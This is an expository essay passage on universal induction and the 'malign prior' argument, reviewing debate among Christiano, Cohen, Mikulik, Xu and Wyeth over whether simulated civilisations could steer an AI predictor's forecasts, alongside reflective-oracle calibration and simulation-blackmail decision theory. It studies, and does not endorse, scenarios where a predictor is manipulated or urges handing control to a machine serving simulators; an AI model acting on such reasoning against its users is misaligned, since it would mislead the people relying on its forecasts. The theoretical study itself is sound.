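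The failure is limited, because the probability of the correct copy never falls to zero and someone who always bets on the likelier bit will eventually get every copy right. The rescaled predictor also learns the rule, as the first section mentioned, but the proof doesn't establish how quickly it learns and covers only deterministic rules. Lattimore and colleagues left both gaps as open questions.

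The reflective predictor loses no probability to stalled programs, because the oracle completes their forecasts. It also allows a much simpler proof, which uses a hypothesis that predicts each copy with certainty and gives the same forecast as the predictor at every other position. This hypothesis doesn't need to model the uncopied bits, because its loss on them equals the predictor's. The difference in their total loss therefore comes entirely from the copies, and it can't exceed $K+C$ bits. If that bound is 100 bits, the predictor can give a correct copy a probability of one half or less at most 100 times. This holds even if an adversary reads the forecasts and chooses every uncopied bit to spoil them.

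The bound gives a rate for the reflective predictor. Kusum also proves that this predictor learns partial rules that involve chance, for example that every second bit repeats the previous one with probability 90%. The rate and whether such rules are learned both remain open questions for the rescaled ordinary predictor.

### Calibration on every sequence

A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, the events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. A Bayesian predictor always assigns probability zero to being miscalibrated, but it can still be miscalibrated if its beliefs are wrong. Kusum proves that the reflective predictor satisfies a form of calibration on every data sequence.

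The proof uses the fact that if a predictor is miscalibrated, another hypothesis can predict better by correcting its forecasts. Suppose that when the predictor announces a probability between 60% and 70%, the event happens more often than announced. A comparison hypothesis could raise those forecasts slightly. When the announced probability is $p$, it multiplies the probability of a 1 by $1+y(1-p)$ and the probability of a 0 by $1-yp$, where $y$ is a small positive number. The adjusted probabilities still add up to 1. If the outcomes exceed the forecasts by $e$ on average, the adjustment raises the natural log of the probability assigned to the outcomes by an average of at least $ye-y^2$ per forecast.

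This gain is positive whenever $y$ is smaller than $e$, and over enough forecasts it would exceed any bound. But the tilted hypothesis is built from the forecasts, so its total gain is bounded, and the average error can't stay above $y$. This holds for every positive $y$, and a downward tilt rules out errors in the other direction. For an average error of ten points, the best tilt is $y=0.05$, which gains at least 0.0025 per forecast. If the total gain is bounded by 1,000 bits, or 693 in natural units, an average error this large can last for at most about 280,000 forecasts.

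The test's weight has to rise and fall gradually at the edges of the range. An adversary that knows each forecast exactly could emit a 0 whenever the forecast is slightly above 50% and a 1 whenever it is slightly below. A test with a sharp cutoff that counts only forecasts above 50% would then find only 0s. A gradual test gives similar weight to forecasts just above and just below 50%, so their errors can cancel. A program also can't run the sharp test reliably, because when a forecast is exactly 50%, no finite number of decimal places shows whether it is above 50%.

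### Who picks the fixed point?

Every fixed point is calibrated. In the bank example of the second section, a predictor could announce a 10% chance of a run in every round and see runs in 10% of rounds, or announce 90% and see them in 90%. Both records are perfectly calibrated, so Kusum's theorem gives no reason to prefer either, even though one of them ruins the bank. Requiring calibration does exclude a predictor that keeps announcing 97% when the actual probability is 94%, which removes the reward for exaggeration, but an accurate forecast can still do harm.

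Evidence sometimes leaves only one consistent forecast. Suppose the program describing the committee whose members vote yes with the published probability has a weight of 70%. After a few early approvals, the other hypotheses together predict approval with probability 95%. The forecast $q$ must satisfy $q = 0.7f(q)+0.3\times0.95$, and the only solution is about 98%. But if the committee's program has a weight of 90%, the predictor has a better description of the world, yet its evidence leaves three solutions, at about 15%, 36% and 99%.

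More than one forecast can be consistent only if the world responds strongly to the forecast. If the hypothesis describing the response has weight $w$ and the slope of $f$ never exceeds $1/w$, there is just one solution. For the committee, whose steepest slope is 1.5, the oracle can return only one forecast until the weight exceeds two thirds. For an eclipse, it can return only one at any weight, because the forecast doesn't affect the outcome.

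When there are several fixed points, a reflective oracle needn't favour the stable ones. The newspaper that corrected its forecasts step by step drifted away from 50% because each correction enlarged the error. The oracle gives answers that already satisfy the equation, without successive corrections, so a forecast near the unstable middle point is as acceptable as the others.

The oracle's answers are even less constrained for programs that consult only themselves or never finish. Wyeth and colleagues show that one can fix the answers about a self-contained group of programs in any consistent way, then extend them to a reflective oracle for all programs. For a program that runs forever without output, any answers are consistent as long as they correspond to definite probabilities. So for any sequence, even one that no computer could produce, some oracle turns this trivial program into a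 perfect predictor.

This dependence is more serious than the dependence on a programming language, because there may be no translator between two oracles, and one oracle's class may include a hypothesis that the other's lacks. Wyeth and colleagues prove that each computable hypothesis, however, has a single program that works with every reflective oracle, so the predictor's loss bound relative to that hypothesis doesn't depend on which oracle is used.

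Fallenstein and colleagues acknowledged that no real predictor has a reflective oracle, and they expected real systems to need some way of being uncertain about mathematical facts instead. Players who predict each other must also all share one oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify, though they speculate that it might suit members of a common culture.

A computer can approximate a reflective oracle in the same weak sense that it can approximate ordinary universal induction. Its answers eventually settle, but nobody can tell when. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed this in 2016, and Wyeth and colleagues extended the method beyond yes-or-no outputs. The computer lists all possible questions and searches for answers to the first, then to the first two, and so on, using finer probabilities at each stage. At stage $k$ it runs each program for at most $k$ steps and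 checks the answers for contradictions. If it can't extend its current answers consistently, it goes back and tries others. The answers settle because it revises each stage only finitely often.

The search needs only to find a consistent answer at each stage, so the proof works whichever answer is tried first. For Conformist, trying yes first could lead to a program that always outputs 1, while trying no first could lead to one that always outputs 0. Anyone implementing the search would have to choose an order, and that choice could determine which of several accurate forecasts the predictor announces.

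## Could the inhabitants of a simpler world steer the predictions?

So far, hypotheses have gained influence over forecasts mostly through luck or selection. In 2016 the researcher Paul Christiano argued that some might contain agents who influence forecasts deliberately. Some short programs in the mixture generate whole worlds. If intelligent life evolves in such a world, its inhabitants could work out that their behaviour affects what their program predicts, and could then choose the predictions. Christiano believes that programs of this kind probably hold most of the weight whenever someone uses the universal prior for an important decision. This argument, known as the malign-prior argument, requires that somebody act on the forecast, but it doesn't require the data to depend on the forecast.

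### From a short program to a chosen forecast

Christiano imagines a predictor that receives bits from a camera and guides economically important decisions. The ordinary explanation of those bits is a program that simulates the predictor's world and reads off the camera's data. This program needs a long pointer to locate that data, for the reasons given in the first section, so a program that produces the same bits another way might be shorter.

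*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* illustrates such a detour with an invented programming language in which the programmer must type every letter ten times, except inside quotation marks. The shortest way to write almost any long program in this language is to type one command that runs quoted text as ordinary Python, then put the program in quotation marks. Nearly every short program therefore runs through Python and inherits any security flaws in Python. In the malign-prior argument, the detour goes through another civilisation instead of Python.

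The detour begins with a program that generates a simple world. Christiano guesses that a Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes according to a table of rules, might need only two to four internal states to produce physics rich enough for life. Xu estimates that a program based on Conway's Game of Life would take 16 bytes, or 128 bits. He counts about 4 bytes for the rules in the most favourable language, 8 for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 for a rule that reads out one cell at long intervals, then rounds up. The 8 bytes are a guess, since nobody knows of such a pattern, and he gives a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes for the whole program. Running time doesn't count towards a program's length, so life can take as long as it needs to evolve and spread.

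The inhabitants eventually discover the laws of their world and notice that a very short program could generate it. Many programs generate the same world but use different pointers to read data out of it, and each way of reading out data is an output channel. The inhabitants rank the channels by simplicity and look for simple ones they can control.

The inhabitants also simulate other worlds and look for civilisations that use universal induction to make important decisions. When they find one, they copy the history of its camera into their channels. The programs that read those channels therefore match the camera's history and keep their weight, while programs that predicted it wrongly lose theirs. Whatever the inhabitants send next becomes part of the forecast. Their plan to deceive does not make the program longer, because the program contains only the laws of their world and a pointer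 to the channel. When it would benefit them to deviate from the camera's true data is a separate question.

In 2018 Vlad Mikulik reduced the argument to one premise. He proposed that, for some sequences, specifying a world containing someone who decides to produce the sequence takes fewer bits than specifying the process that really produces it. If so, most of the sequence's prior weight comes from the deliberate imitation. Mikulik found the premise plausible for some sequences but doubted that it holds for most. Xu likewise describes the argument as closer to a claim that at least one such world exists than to a claim about all of them. A single simple world whose inhabitants wanted to steer the predictions would be enough, even if most civilisations had no interest in doing so.

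### How the inhabitants save on the pointer

A camera that guides an important decision is as hard to locate as a camera nobody watches. Suppose only one data stream in a quadrillion is worth influencing. A program that picks streams without regard to importance spreads its weight over all of them. The inhabitants spread theirs over only the important ones, which gives each a quadrillion times as much weight and saves about 50 bits. An ordinary program could save as much only if it contained a definition of an important decision made with the universal prior, and Christiano expects that definition to be long. The inhabitants' program doesn't need to contain the definition because the inhabitants understand the idea themselves.

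They get another clue from their own physics. Inhabitants whose world has an unusually short program in some programming language can concentrate on users whose prior is built on that language, since the program has little weight in other priors. Christiano calls this the anthropic update. Xu guesses that it narrows the search to between one world in a million and one in a billion, which saves 20 to 30 bits, and that ignoring unimportant decisions saves another 10.

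The inhabitants don't need to know which of these users they are dealing with. They can reproduce important data streams in proportion to how often those streams occur across all the worlds they care about. No other forecast has a lower average log loss over those streams, so on average the inhabitants' share of the mixture can only grow as data arrive. In a reply to Christiano, Michael Cohen points out that this holds only for inhabitants who control everything their program prints. He thinks such inhabitants have very little weight to begin with.

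### Comparing the lengths

In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), Cole Wyeth quotes a comparison by Wei Dai that measures both explanations in the same way. The length of the program for the predicting world is

$$K(\text{laws}) + K(\text{start}\mid\text{laws}) + K(\text{pointer}\mid\text{laws, start}),$$

where the bar means "given". The program for the simulating world has the same three parts. For simplicity, Dai gives both worlds the same laws and lets them differ only in their starting conditions. The simulators build a trillion physical replicas of the predicting world, with hidden machines that can intervene at crucial moments, and the pointer leads to one of the replicas. Their technology and their plans add no length because they arise when the laws run forward from the starting conditions.

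Dai concludes that each replica has roughly the same weight as the original, so a trillion replicas together far outweigh it. This holds only if a civilisation able to use universal induction is fairly likely to build such simulations. Dai thinks the number of replicas would more than make up for the civilisations that don't build them.

The comparison also assumes that the simulators replicate this predicting world rather than another. The table shows why that matters. Its lengths are all invented, and its simulators send the camera's history through a channel, as in Christiano's version, instead of building replicas.

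| Part of the program | Predicting world | Simulating world, good aim | Simulating world, poor aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws | 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits |
| Starting conditions | 200 bits | 200 bits | 200 bits |
| Pointer | 300 bits | 170 bits | 320 bits |
| Total | 1,500 bits | 1,370 bits | 1,520 bits |

The predicting world's pointer leads to the camera. The simulating world's pointer includes 60 bits for a channel that the inhabitants control and 10 bits because only about one such civilisation in a thousand makes the attempt. The remaining 100 bits are needed because the inhabitants have many targets and send this camera's data with probability $2^{-100}$. With these numbers, the simulating world outweighs the predicting world by a factor of $2^{130}$. In the last column, only the chance of picking this camera changes, to $2^{-250}$, which puts the predicting world ahead by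 20 bits, or a factor of about a million.

A short calculation shows what determines the inhabitants' aim. Let $w$ be the weight of the ordinary program for this camera, and $W$ the combined weight of the ordinary programs for all data streams worth influencing. Let $S$ be the combined weight of the programs whose inhabitants control a channel and use it to influence such streams. If they choose targets in proportion to weight, they pick this camera with probability $w/W$. Their weight on its data is then

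$$S \times \frac{w}{W}, \quad\text{which is greater than } w \text{ exactly when } S > W.$$

The camera's weight $w$ cancels, so how hard this particular camera is to describe doesn't matter. Cohen noticed the same cancellation in his exchange with Christiano. In the table, $S$ is $2^{-1270}$ in both versions of the simulating world, while $W$ is $2^{-1400}$ when the aim is good and $2^{-1250}$ when it is poor.

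Simple worlds with life in them contribute to both totals, since some of their inhabitants will build predictors and others will try to influence predictors elsewhere. The bits needed to specify such a world therefore largely cancel. The comparison then depends on whether it takes fewer bits to specify a channel that a civilisation can control and chooses to use, or a camera whose data matter to somebody. Christiano thinks the channel takes far fewer, because it could be anything a civilisation is able to shape, including the most energetic events in its universe, while the camera is a small and arbitrary object.

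### Can the inhabitants know what gets read?

Cohen's main objection was that the inhabitants can't find the output channel. In the kind of Turing machine he considered, the world exists on the machine's work tapes, and the machine prints its predictions on a separate output tape that it never reads. Nothing on the output tape can affect the world, so no experiment in the world can reveal what the machine prints. For every machine that prints a 1 in some situation, an equally likely machine prints a 0 in the same situation.

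Cohen gave an example with ten internal states and three tapes, each showing a 0 or a 1, which makes 80 possible situations. In each situation, the machine might print a 0, print a 1 or print nothing. The inhabitants could understand their physics perfectly and still face $3^{80}$ equally likely output rules, or about 127 bits of uncertainty. He argued that intelligence and effort don't help here, because no guessing strategy does better than chance.

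He added that the output is unlikely to come from a conspicuously simple region of the inhabitants' world. If their program has a lot of weight, it is probably among the simplest programs that print its data, but a much simpler program could print the contents of a simple region. The output would therefore have to reflect complicated features of their society. To control those features, the inhabitants would have to reorganise things they value, and most of them would object.

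Christiano replied that the ordinary program has the same problem. The people who built the camera also knew nothing about output rules, and a rule that reads exactly their camera is extraordinarily unlikely. If the physics were the Game of Life, the camera's stored data would be a random-looking arrangement of cells drifting across the grid, and a program would need a lot of extra code to find them. Inhabitants could make their data easier for a program to read by repeating the data in many places, sending them out at unprecedented energies or arranging matter in star-sized clumps. They could use all of these methods at once and ignore channels they had no hope of controlling.

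The symmetry between 0 and 1 doesn't stop the inhabitants from steering the forecast. If they want it to favour a 1 after the camera's history, they send the whole history followed by a 1. A program that inverts their signal also inverts the history, so its first bit doesn't match the camera's and it is ruled out. The inhabitants therefore can't promote a 0 by mistake. They don't need to know which output rule is the real one, because the prior contains programs with every output rule and the data rule out those that don't fit.

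Another difficulty is that many simple channels start printing at the beginning of time, long before anyone exists to control them. Christiano answers that the ordinary program has the same problem, since it must skip the billions of years before the camera exists. A program could start reading after a long delay, and Xu notes that some enormous numbers have very short descriptions. One reader of Mikulik's post suggested a program that waits for a short trigger pattern that would hardly ever occur naturally. This would give the inhabitants as much time to think as they liked.

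Cohen conceded that the inhabitants aren't completely ignorant, since writing a particular 1,000-bit string somewhere in their world would make their program slightly more likely to print it. He still thought their control would be extremely limited. Christiano's replies seem to answer the claim that the inhabitants' effort gains nothing, but they leave open how many bits it gains, and he and Cohen never agreed on that.

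### An honest program with the same advantage

Cohen had a better objection. If the inhabitants gain an advantage by restricting attention to important data streams, a program could do the same without them. It would search possible worlds for data that someone uses with the universal prior to make an important decision, then print those data in proportion to their weights. Such a program would have the same $1/W$ advantage and would never deceive anyone. If its weight is $D$, it outweighs the inhabitants whenever $D > S$.

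Cohen estimated how many bits each alternative requires. His ranges are 50% intervals for what he would estimate after an hour's further thought.

| Requirement | Cohen's estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent life emerges | 18 bits | 10–50 |
| The program has not yet printed anything | 18 bits | 10–30 |
| The inhabitants guess a channel correctly | 40 bits | 18–150 |
| They decide to reproduce important data | 15 bits | 8–35 |
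| They decide to deviate later | 5 bits | 1–12 |
| **Total for the inhabitants** | **96 bits** | |
| **Honest program** | **30 bits** | 18–100 |

By these numbers the honest program is 66 bits shorter and outweighs the inhabitants by a factor of about $10^{20}$. Cohen later lowered the figure for the channel to 25 bits, which reduces the difference to 51 bits. But the low ends of the inhabitants' ranges add up to 47 bits, and the honest program's upper figure is 100, so his estimates allow either to have more weight.

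Christiano disputed several of the entries. The last two decisions add 20 bits, which means that only one civilisation in a million would go through with the plan. He found that surprisingly low, though not indefensible. He also argued that if the honest program may search many worlds for important predictors, its rival should be a program that searches many worlds for signals deliberately created to be found. He thought virtually any way of specifying important predictors would have a simpler counterpart that specifies such signals. Cohen agreed that a search would take fewer bits, but he estimated that the two kinds of search were within about 8 to 15 bits of each other. The search for signals also needs extra instructions for decoding them and choosing between conflicting ones.

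They also disagreed about how many bits it takes to describe the universal prior inside one of its own programs. Christiano had written that it takes far more than describing a simple world with life in it, since even a compact interpreter for a programming language is longer than the simplest universes. Cohen answered that the inhabitants have the same overhead, since they can influence the prior only if their world supports powerful computers. He thought that worlds where useful computation arises by itself are at least as common as worlds where life does.

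### Would they pay for the simulations?

To choose good targets, the inhabitants must find out which civilisations use universal induction and what their cameras have recorded. In 2018 a LessWrong user called X4vier doubted that this would be worth the effort, because simulating many kinds of universe would take a lot of computing power and give the inhabitants only a small influence over some stranger's beliefs. They might prefer to use that power for things they value directly, such as simulations of happy copies of themselves.

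Christiano replied that the inhabitants could do the work once and then broadcast the results over many channels. Xu similarly argues that the work required is fairly fixed while the number of worlds to influence is large, and adds that in a universe with vast computing power, simulating smaller universes might take little of that power. The inhabitants can also use fast channels by computing the whole message before sending it, provided their physics lets them change the channel quickly enough.

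But camera data depend on the exact history of a world, down to where people stand and how the light falls. Christiano acknowledged that precise historical simulations could require a lot of computation and that simulations using less would predict real data less well, so the universal prior might be benign once it is conditioned on real data. He thought this wouldn't help a person reasoning about the prior much, since they can't tell an exact simulation from a slightly inaccurate one any better than the simulators can. The universal prior is also uncomputable, an objection raised in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, so the inhabitants could only reason about it approximately.

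The inhabitants needn't commit their whole civilisation to the plan. In a story Christiano wrote to illustrate the argument, they act with a probability of 1%, which divides the weight of their programs by 100, a loss of only about 7 bits. If their lead is large, this barely reduces their influence. Suppose their programs outweigh the ordinary one by 1,000 to 1, giving them 99.9% of the combined weight. If they act only half the time, they still hold 99.8%, and even at 1% they hold 91%. Cohen thought this an odd way to make decisions, since someone who finds a pair of shoes too expensive gains nothing by buying them with a probability of 1%. But the shoe buyer's benefit shrinks in proportion to the probability, while the inhabitants' influence hardly shrinks until their lead is nearly gone.

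Whether the inhabitants have a motive to steer the predictions depends on what happens to them after a wrong one. Cohen argued that inhabitants who believe they are in a simulation would expect it to end as soon as their program made a mistake, so most of them would want to keep everything running normally. Christiano answered that nobody runs the exact universal prior. The inhabitants exist only as something a person in the predicting world reasons about, so a wrong prediction doesn't shut down their world. But they can affect that person's decisions only if the person reasons about them well enough to predict correctly what they do. Christiano expected this to be the main point of disagreement for many people. If no civilisation found it a good enough reason to act, he wrote, the whole argument would fail.

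### What if the simulators want different things?

X4vier also objected that any one civilisation would be competing with many others in similarly simple worlds with opposing aims, so each would have little influence and few would try. Christiano replied that this can't show the prior to be benign, because if few civilisations try to influence it, each attempt has a large effect and is worth making. Attempts stop being worthwhile only once manipulators hold most of the weight. The reply works if some civilisations would respond to the incentive, which again depends on their motives and the resources required.

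Xu gives several reasons why opposing influences might not cancel out. A world's weight falls exponentially with the length of the program that describes it, so the simplest interested world may outweigh the rest combined. Civilisations with different values may care about different decisions. Even a hundred equally weighted rivals could share the influence if each acted with a probability of 1%, which would give each a hundredth of the benefit on average.

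Even if opposing attempts to steer the forecast cancelled out, the forecast could still be wrong. Suppose an event has a true probability of 90%, and two equally weighted groups of simulators hold nearly all the weight. If one group predicts 99% and the other 1%, the mixture's forecast is about 50%, which favours neither group but is far from 90%.

Christiano expects rival civilisations to bargain instead of wasting resources competing, although he describes his confidence in this as a minority view. They could not exchange messages, so each would have to work out what the others would accept and act on it, which is known as acausal trade. One sceptical reader asked for a model with a set of simple programs that nobody had selected for their willingness to cooperate, and for some estimate of how many would reach such agreements. Another reader pointed to a theorem by Andrew Critch about programs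 with limited computing time that can prove facts about each other's code. The theorem shows how two programs might coordinate if each can read the other's code, but not how often worlds that weren't selected for cooperation would do so.

### Does it matter in practice?

X4vier thought the various penalties together might reduce the manipulators' weight to a reasonable level, but he did not claim to have refuted the argument, and he described the subject as very hard to think about clearly. *Malign Prior Arguments*, LessWrong's list of posts on the subject, also includes Charlie Steiner's "The Solomonoff prior is malign. It's not a big deal.", published in August 2022.

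Some people who have explained the argument have similar doubts. Mikulik observed that hardly anyone would use the exact universal prior. If the simulators realise this, they have little reason to spend resources on manipulating it, although some might do so by mistake. Replying to readers of his essay, Xu agreed that the prior's malignity probably doesn't matter in practice because the prior is so hard to approximate, but he thought similar arguments apply to cases that do matter. Christiano had in mind a system that reasons abstractly about the universal prior and bases decisions on its conclusions, so nobody has to run the prior. Such a system is the most likely to be manipulated, but it could also notice the problem, and Mikulik thought it would have to be rather naive not to.

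### Wyeth's reassessment

Wyeth used to reject the argument because he considered universal induction a correct way to reason. He thought that if it gives a high probability to being in a simulation, then so should we, and nobody is being attacked. (The next section discusses whether that belief would be a mistake.) He changed his mind after conversations at a conference, mainly with Sam Eisenstat, who persuaded him that universal induction lacks a piece of knowledge that people have.

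People know that anything making inferences about our universe is part of it, but universal induction does not assume this. Before it sees any data, it treats bits recorded inside a star or a random dust cloud much like bits from a sensor attached to a robot or a brain. The ordinary hypothesis therefore needs extra bits to specify that the data come from a sensor of this kind. The simulators care only about decision makers, so their hypothesis already includes most of that information without extra bits. Wyeth had previously assumed that their pointer would also need the full number of bits to pick out the planet, and so had seen no advantage in the simulators' hypothesis.

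He now thinks the comparison depends on whether describing the simulating world's physics takes more bits than it saves. He isn't sure, but he doubts that it saves many more than it takes. Intelligent life fills the simulating world, so a program that already has that world's physics needs few extra bits to specify what intelligence is. This makes a pointer to an inhabited planet short. If he is right, the simulating world can't have the enormous lead shown in the middle column of the invented table.

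Wyeth lists several conditions for the simulating world. It must be simple, and intelligent life must evolve there by itself, because a program that already contains a description of intelligence could use it to find the predictor directly. Wyeth credits Demski with the point that life probably also has to evolve fairly quickly, since a pointer to a very late time may be long. Xu notes that some huge numbers have short descriptions, but this helps only if the inhabitants still exist at one of those times and control what the program reads. The inhabitants must also have a lot of computing power and care a great deal about influencing other mathematically possible worlds, though Wyeth suspects that caring about this is a philosophical mistake. They may have to coordinate with other simulators whose behaviour they can't easily work out.

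The predicting world must be computable and preferably simple, or the simulators will need far more simulations to include it. Its inhabitants must be able to reason about the simulators, at least approximately, or the simulators' intentions can't affect what the inhabitants do.

Even if both worlds meet every condition, Wyeth expects the simulators' hypothesis to start without a drastic advantage and lose weight over time. He concludes that the argument's logic is not obviously flawed, but guesses that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice. He says he doesn't know whether the question is purely academic.

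### The numbers that would settle it

The dispute depends on three weights: $S$ for the simulators, $W$ for all the ordinary programs whose data are worth influencing, and $D$ for the honest program that searches for such data directly. The simulators dominate only if $S$ is larger than both $W$ and $D$. Christiano thought the comparison overwhelmingly favoured the simulators and was mainly unsure whether advanced civilisations would want to take part. Cohen estimated that the honest program is ahead by 51 to 66 bits.

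To calculate $S$, someone would have to know which short programs produce intelligent life. Writing down the physics is comparatively easy, but nobody can run the programs for long enough to find out. They would also have to know what fraction of civilisations would try to influence strangers in other worlds, and the only civilisation available for study has not yet faced that choice. $W$ depends on how often civilisations everywhere use universal induction for important decisions. For $D$, someone could try to write the program, which would give an upper limit on its length. But no general method can find the shortest program for a task, so a shorter version might always exist.

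All three weights also depend on the programming language. For instance, the honest program would need only a few bits in a language with a built-in command for listing important predictors. Even with exact values of $S$, $W$ and $D$, we could therefore answer the question for only one language.

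## If the predictor says it is probably simulated, is that an error, and how should its user act?

If the simulators' programs held most of the weight, the forecast would mostly reflect what the simulators planned to show next, and the mixture would in effect assign a high probability to its data coming from a simulation. The simulators may have manipulated the predictor, or the predictor may have weighted a real possibility correctly, in which case its user has learned something surprising but true.

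### Why the forecast might be right

Philosophers have studied a similar problem about self-locating belief, which is belief about who or where in the world one is. In Adam Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with Self-Locating Belief* (2004), Dr. Evil sits in a battlestation that nobody can attack. An enemy that never lies tells him that it has created a duplicate of him with exactly the same experiences, and that it will torture the duplicate unless the duplicate surrenders. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should now think he is as likely to be the duplicate as the original, and that he therefore has a reason to surrender.

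Elga distinguishes Dr. Evil's uncertainty from ordinary scepticism. Someone who wonders whether the whole world is an illusion is comparing two possible worlds, and can consider one far less likely. Dr. Evil knows that his world contains both Dr. Evil and his duplicate, but doesn't know which one he is.

Elga concluded that Dr. Evil should give in, but a 2007 blog post, *Adam Elga on deterrence*, quotes him as "not entirely comfortable" with this and includes a guess that he wouldn't give in himself. In *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* (2005), Weatherson rejects the principle of equal probabilities. He argues that such principles usually involve confusing risk (known odds) with uncertainty (unknown odds) and tend to produce incoherent views in paradoxical cases.

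Even if Elga is right, the predictor's case is weaker than Dr. Evil's. The predictor has received no trustworthy message that the duplicates exist. Its only evidence for the simulators is that their programs are short, so a mistake in how the prior counts bits carries over to the conclusion.

### Why it might be an error

Wyeth thinks the prior makes such a mistake, because under it the ordinary hypothesis needs extra bits to specify that a predictor is processing the data. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, he compares the result to an argument for God aimed at someone who believes the mind is separate from the physical world. According to that argument, it would be surprising to find yourself a thinking being instead of a rock. Perhaps another thinking being made the universe and takes a personal interest in you, so you should find out what it wants.

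The weak point is the predictor's surprise at its own situation. Only a thinker can ask why it is what it is, so anyone who asks should already expect to be one. Universal induction does not account for this. Wyeth writes that it would be surprised to be "running inside of a robot", and that this surprise could lead it to strange conclusions.

The invented table in the previous section shows how much this could matter. The predicting world took 1,500 bits, including 300 for the pointer, and the simulating world took 1,370. Suppose 200 of the pointer's bits only specify that the data feed a working predictor. An inductor built to assume that it is embedded in the world would not count those 200 bits, so the predicting world would take 1,300. The simulating world's description would then be 70 bits longer than the predicting world's, instead of 130 bits shorter.

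In Christiano's version, the simulators only have to write the camera's history into a channel. But if an embedded inductor's evidence includes the fact that something is computing its forecasts, they would also have to run the predictor, because a world that prints the right data without running it would contradict that evidence.

Kosoy and Appel propose a formal theory of this kind in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*. Its hypotheses describe physical states and the results of computations together, and a mathematical operation called the bridge transform determines which computations the physical universe runs. An agent can then locate itself by finding where its own program runs, without a separate rule connecting physics to its sensors.

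In AXRP's podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy explains that under the usual approach, an AI and its user can see the same evidence and still disagree about whether they are in a simulation. Robert Aumann's agreement theorem, which normally rules out lasting disagreement between people who share a prior and know each other's opinions, doesn't apply because each observer has a different prior, one over their own observations. Kosoy conjectures that agents who reason physically would agree, though this remains unproved.

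An ordinary inductor might learn that it is embedded. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) compares two agents that use reflective oracles. One starts with separate beliefs about its own behaviour and its environment, and the other starts with a single set of beliefs about both. Their probabilities differ by at most a constant factor, so each can learn what the other assumed from the start. However, the simulators' lead is also a constant factor, and if both factors are around $2^{100}$, the agent may act on the wrong belief long before it learns the right one.

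### The same problem without the universal prior

Correcting the pointer wouldn't fully solve the problem, because a simpler argument doesn't depend on short programs or output channels. It applies to any reasoner that believes most of its copies are in simulations.

Suppose a government must choose between fighting a war and accepting an unfair treaty. It asks an honest and very capable predictor which choice the president will approve of in ten years. The ordinary evidence points to war. But simulating a predictor at a single important moment takes little computation, so some distant civilisation may have run millions of such simulations. If that civilisation prefers the treaty, it can arrange for each simulated predictor to see approval after the treaty and disapproval after the war. A predictor that considers itself one of these copies then forecasts approval for the treaty. The forecast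 is honest, and it may be accurate for nearly all the copies that make it.

The universal prior matters only when the universe is infinite. There may then be infinitely many copies of each kind, so "most" has no meaning until the copies are given weights, for example by description length. In a finite universe, the simulators can win by running more copies instead of having a simpler world.

The predictor must also work out what the simulators want. One commenter under *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* objected that this is impossible, because a hypothesis that allows every kind of simulator makes no specific predictions. Wyeth replied that simulators' values might have regularities that push forecasts in a common direction. For example, many simulators with different aims could benefit if the user handed control to a machine built to serve simulators' interests.

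The user need not share the predictor's conclusion. Suppose there is one unsimulated world, which contains a predictor and its user, and 999 simulations of the predictor. To save computing power, 998 of the simulations contain only the predictor and its inputs, while the other also includes the user as a conscious person. If every copy counts equally, the predictor should assign a 99.9% probability to being in a simulation, but the user should assign only 50%. Both probabilities follow correctly from the same facts, so the user would be wrong to adopt the predictor's.

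### What 99.9% does to a decision

Suppose an agent that makes its own choices has 1,000 copies with identical evidence, 999 of them in simulations. Each simulated copy receives 2 units of value if it complies with the simulators' wishes and nothing if it refuses. The unsimulated copy has 1,000 units, which it loses if it complies and keeps if it refuses.

| Choice | Simulated copy (99.9%) | Unsimulated copy (0.1%) | Expected value |
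|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 2 | 0 | 1.998 |
| Refuse | 0 | 1,000 | 1 |

Complying has the higher expected value, although it costs the only unsimulated copy everything.

The right choice depends on the stakes as much as on the probability. If the reward were 0.01 units instead of 2, complying would still give a better result for 99.9% of the copies, but its expected value would be about 0.01, compared with 1 for refusing. A user who considers only which choice will probably turn out better would comply in both cases. In the treaty example, the government made this mistake by asking for the probability of the president's approval when it needed to know how much each outcome mattered.

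A unit inside a simulation may also be worth less than a unit outside. A short simulation with one inhabitant offers little to gain or lose, while a choice in the unsimulated world can affect billions of people. If simulated units count for a tenth as much, complying is worth about 0.2 and refusing is worth 1. In this example, refusing is better whenever a simulated unit counts for less than about half of an unsimulated one. Someone can therefore believe they are probably in a simulation and still be right to act as if they weren't.

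### Why causal decision theory doesn't help

Causal decision theory, which evaluates an action by what it causes, might seem to offer protection, since nothing the unsimulated copy does can cause an event in the simulators' world. Wyeth similarly wrote in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* that a causal decision theorist pays attention only to the universe it believes it is in, and doesn't trade with others merely because they are "more real".

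Another commenter answered that such an agent doesn't try to influence distant worlds but can still be influenced by them. In the example above, the agent assigns 99.9% probability to being in a simulation. If it is in one, complying causes the reward. Causal decision theory therefore recommends complying. The unsimulated copy has the same evidence, so it complies too.

Wyeth objected to calling this a trade, because believing that you may be in a simulation isn't the same as making a deal with the simulators. The distinction affects the remedy, since an agent with a different decision theory might refuse a bad trade, while a false belief about where the agent is would be a fault in its prior.

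### Refusing in advance

The simulators run the copies only because they expect to gain from the unsimulated agent. If they can foresee that the agent will refuse to do what they want, they have no reason to run the simulations, and the agent can conclude that it probably isn't in one. One commenter used this to argue that malign priors are mainly a problem of decision theory, since the simulators will invade the agent's prior only if the agent would act as though they had.

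This reasoning belongs to updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses a policy by its overall consequences before considering the evidence that a particular copy sees. Kosoy recommends something similar in *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform* for people who study what simulators in other universes might want. Since that knowledge could be dangerous, Kosoy says we would need to commit beforehand not to give in to blackmail from the simulators.

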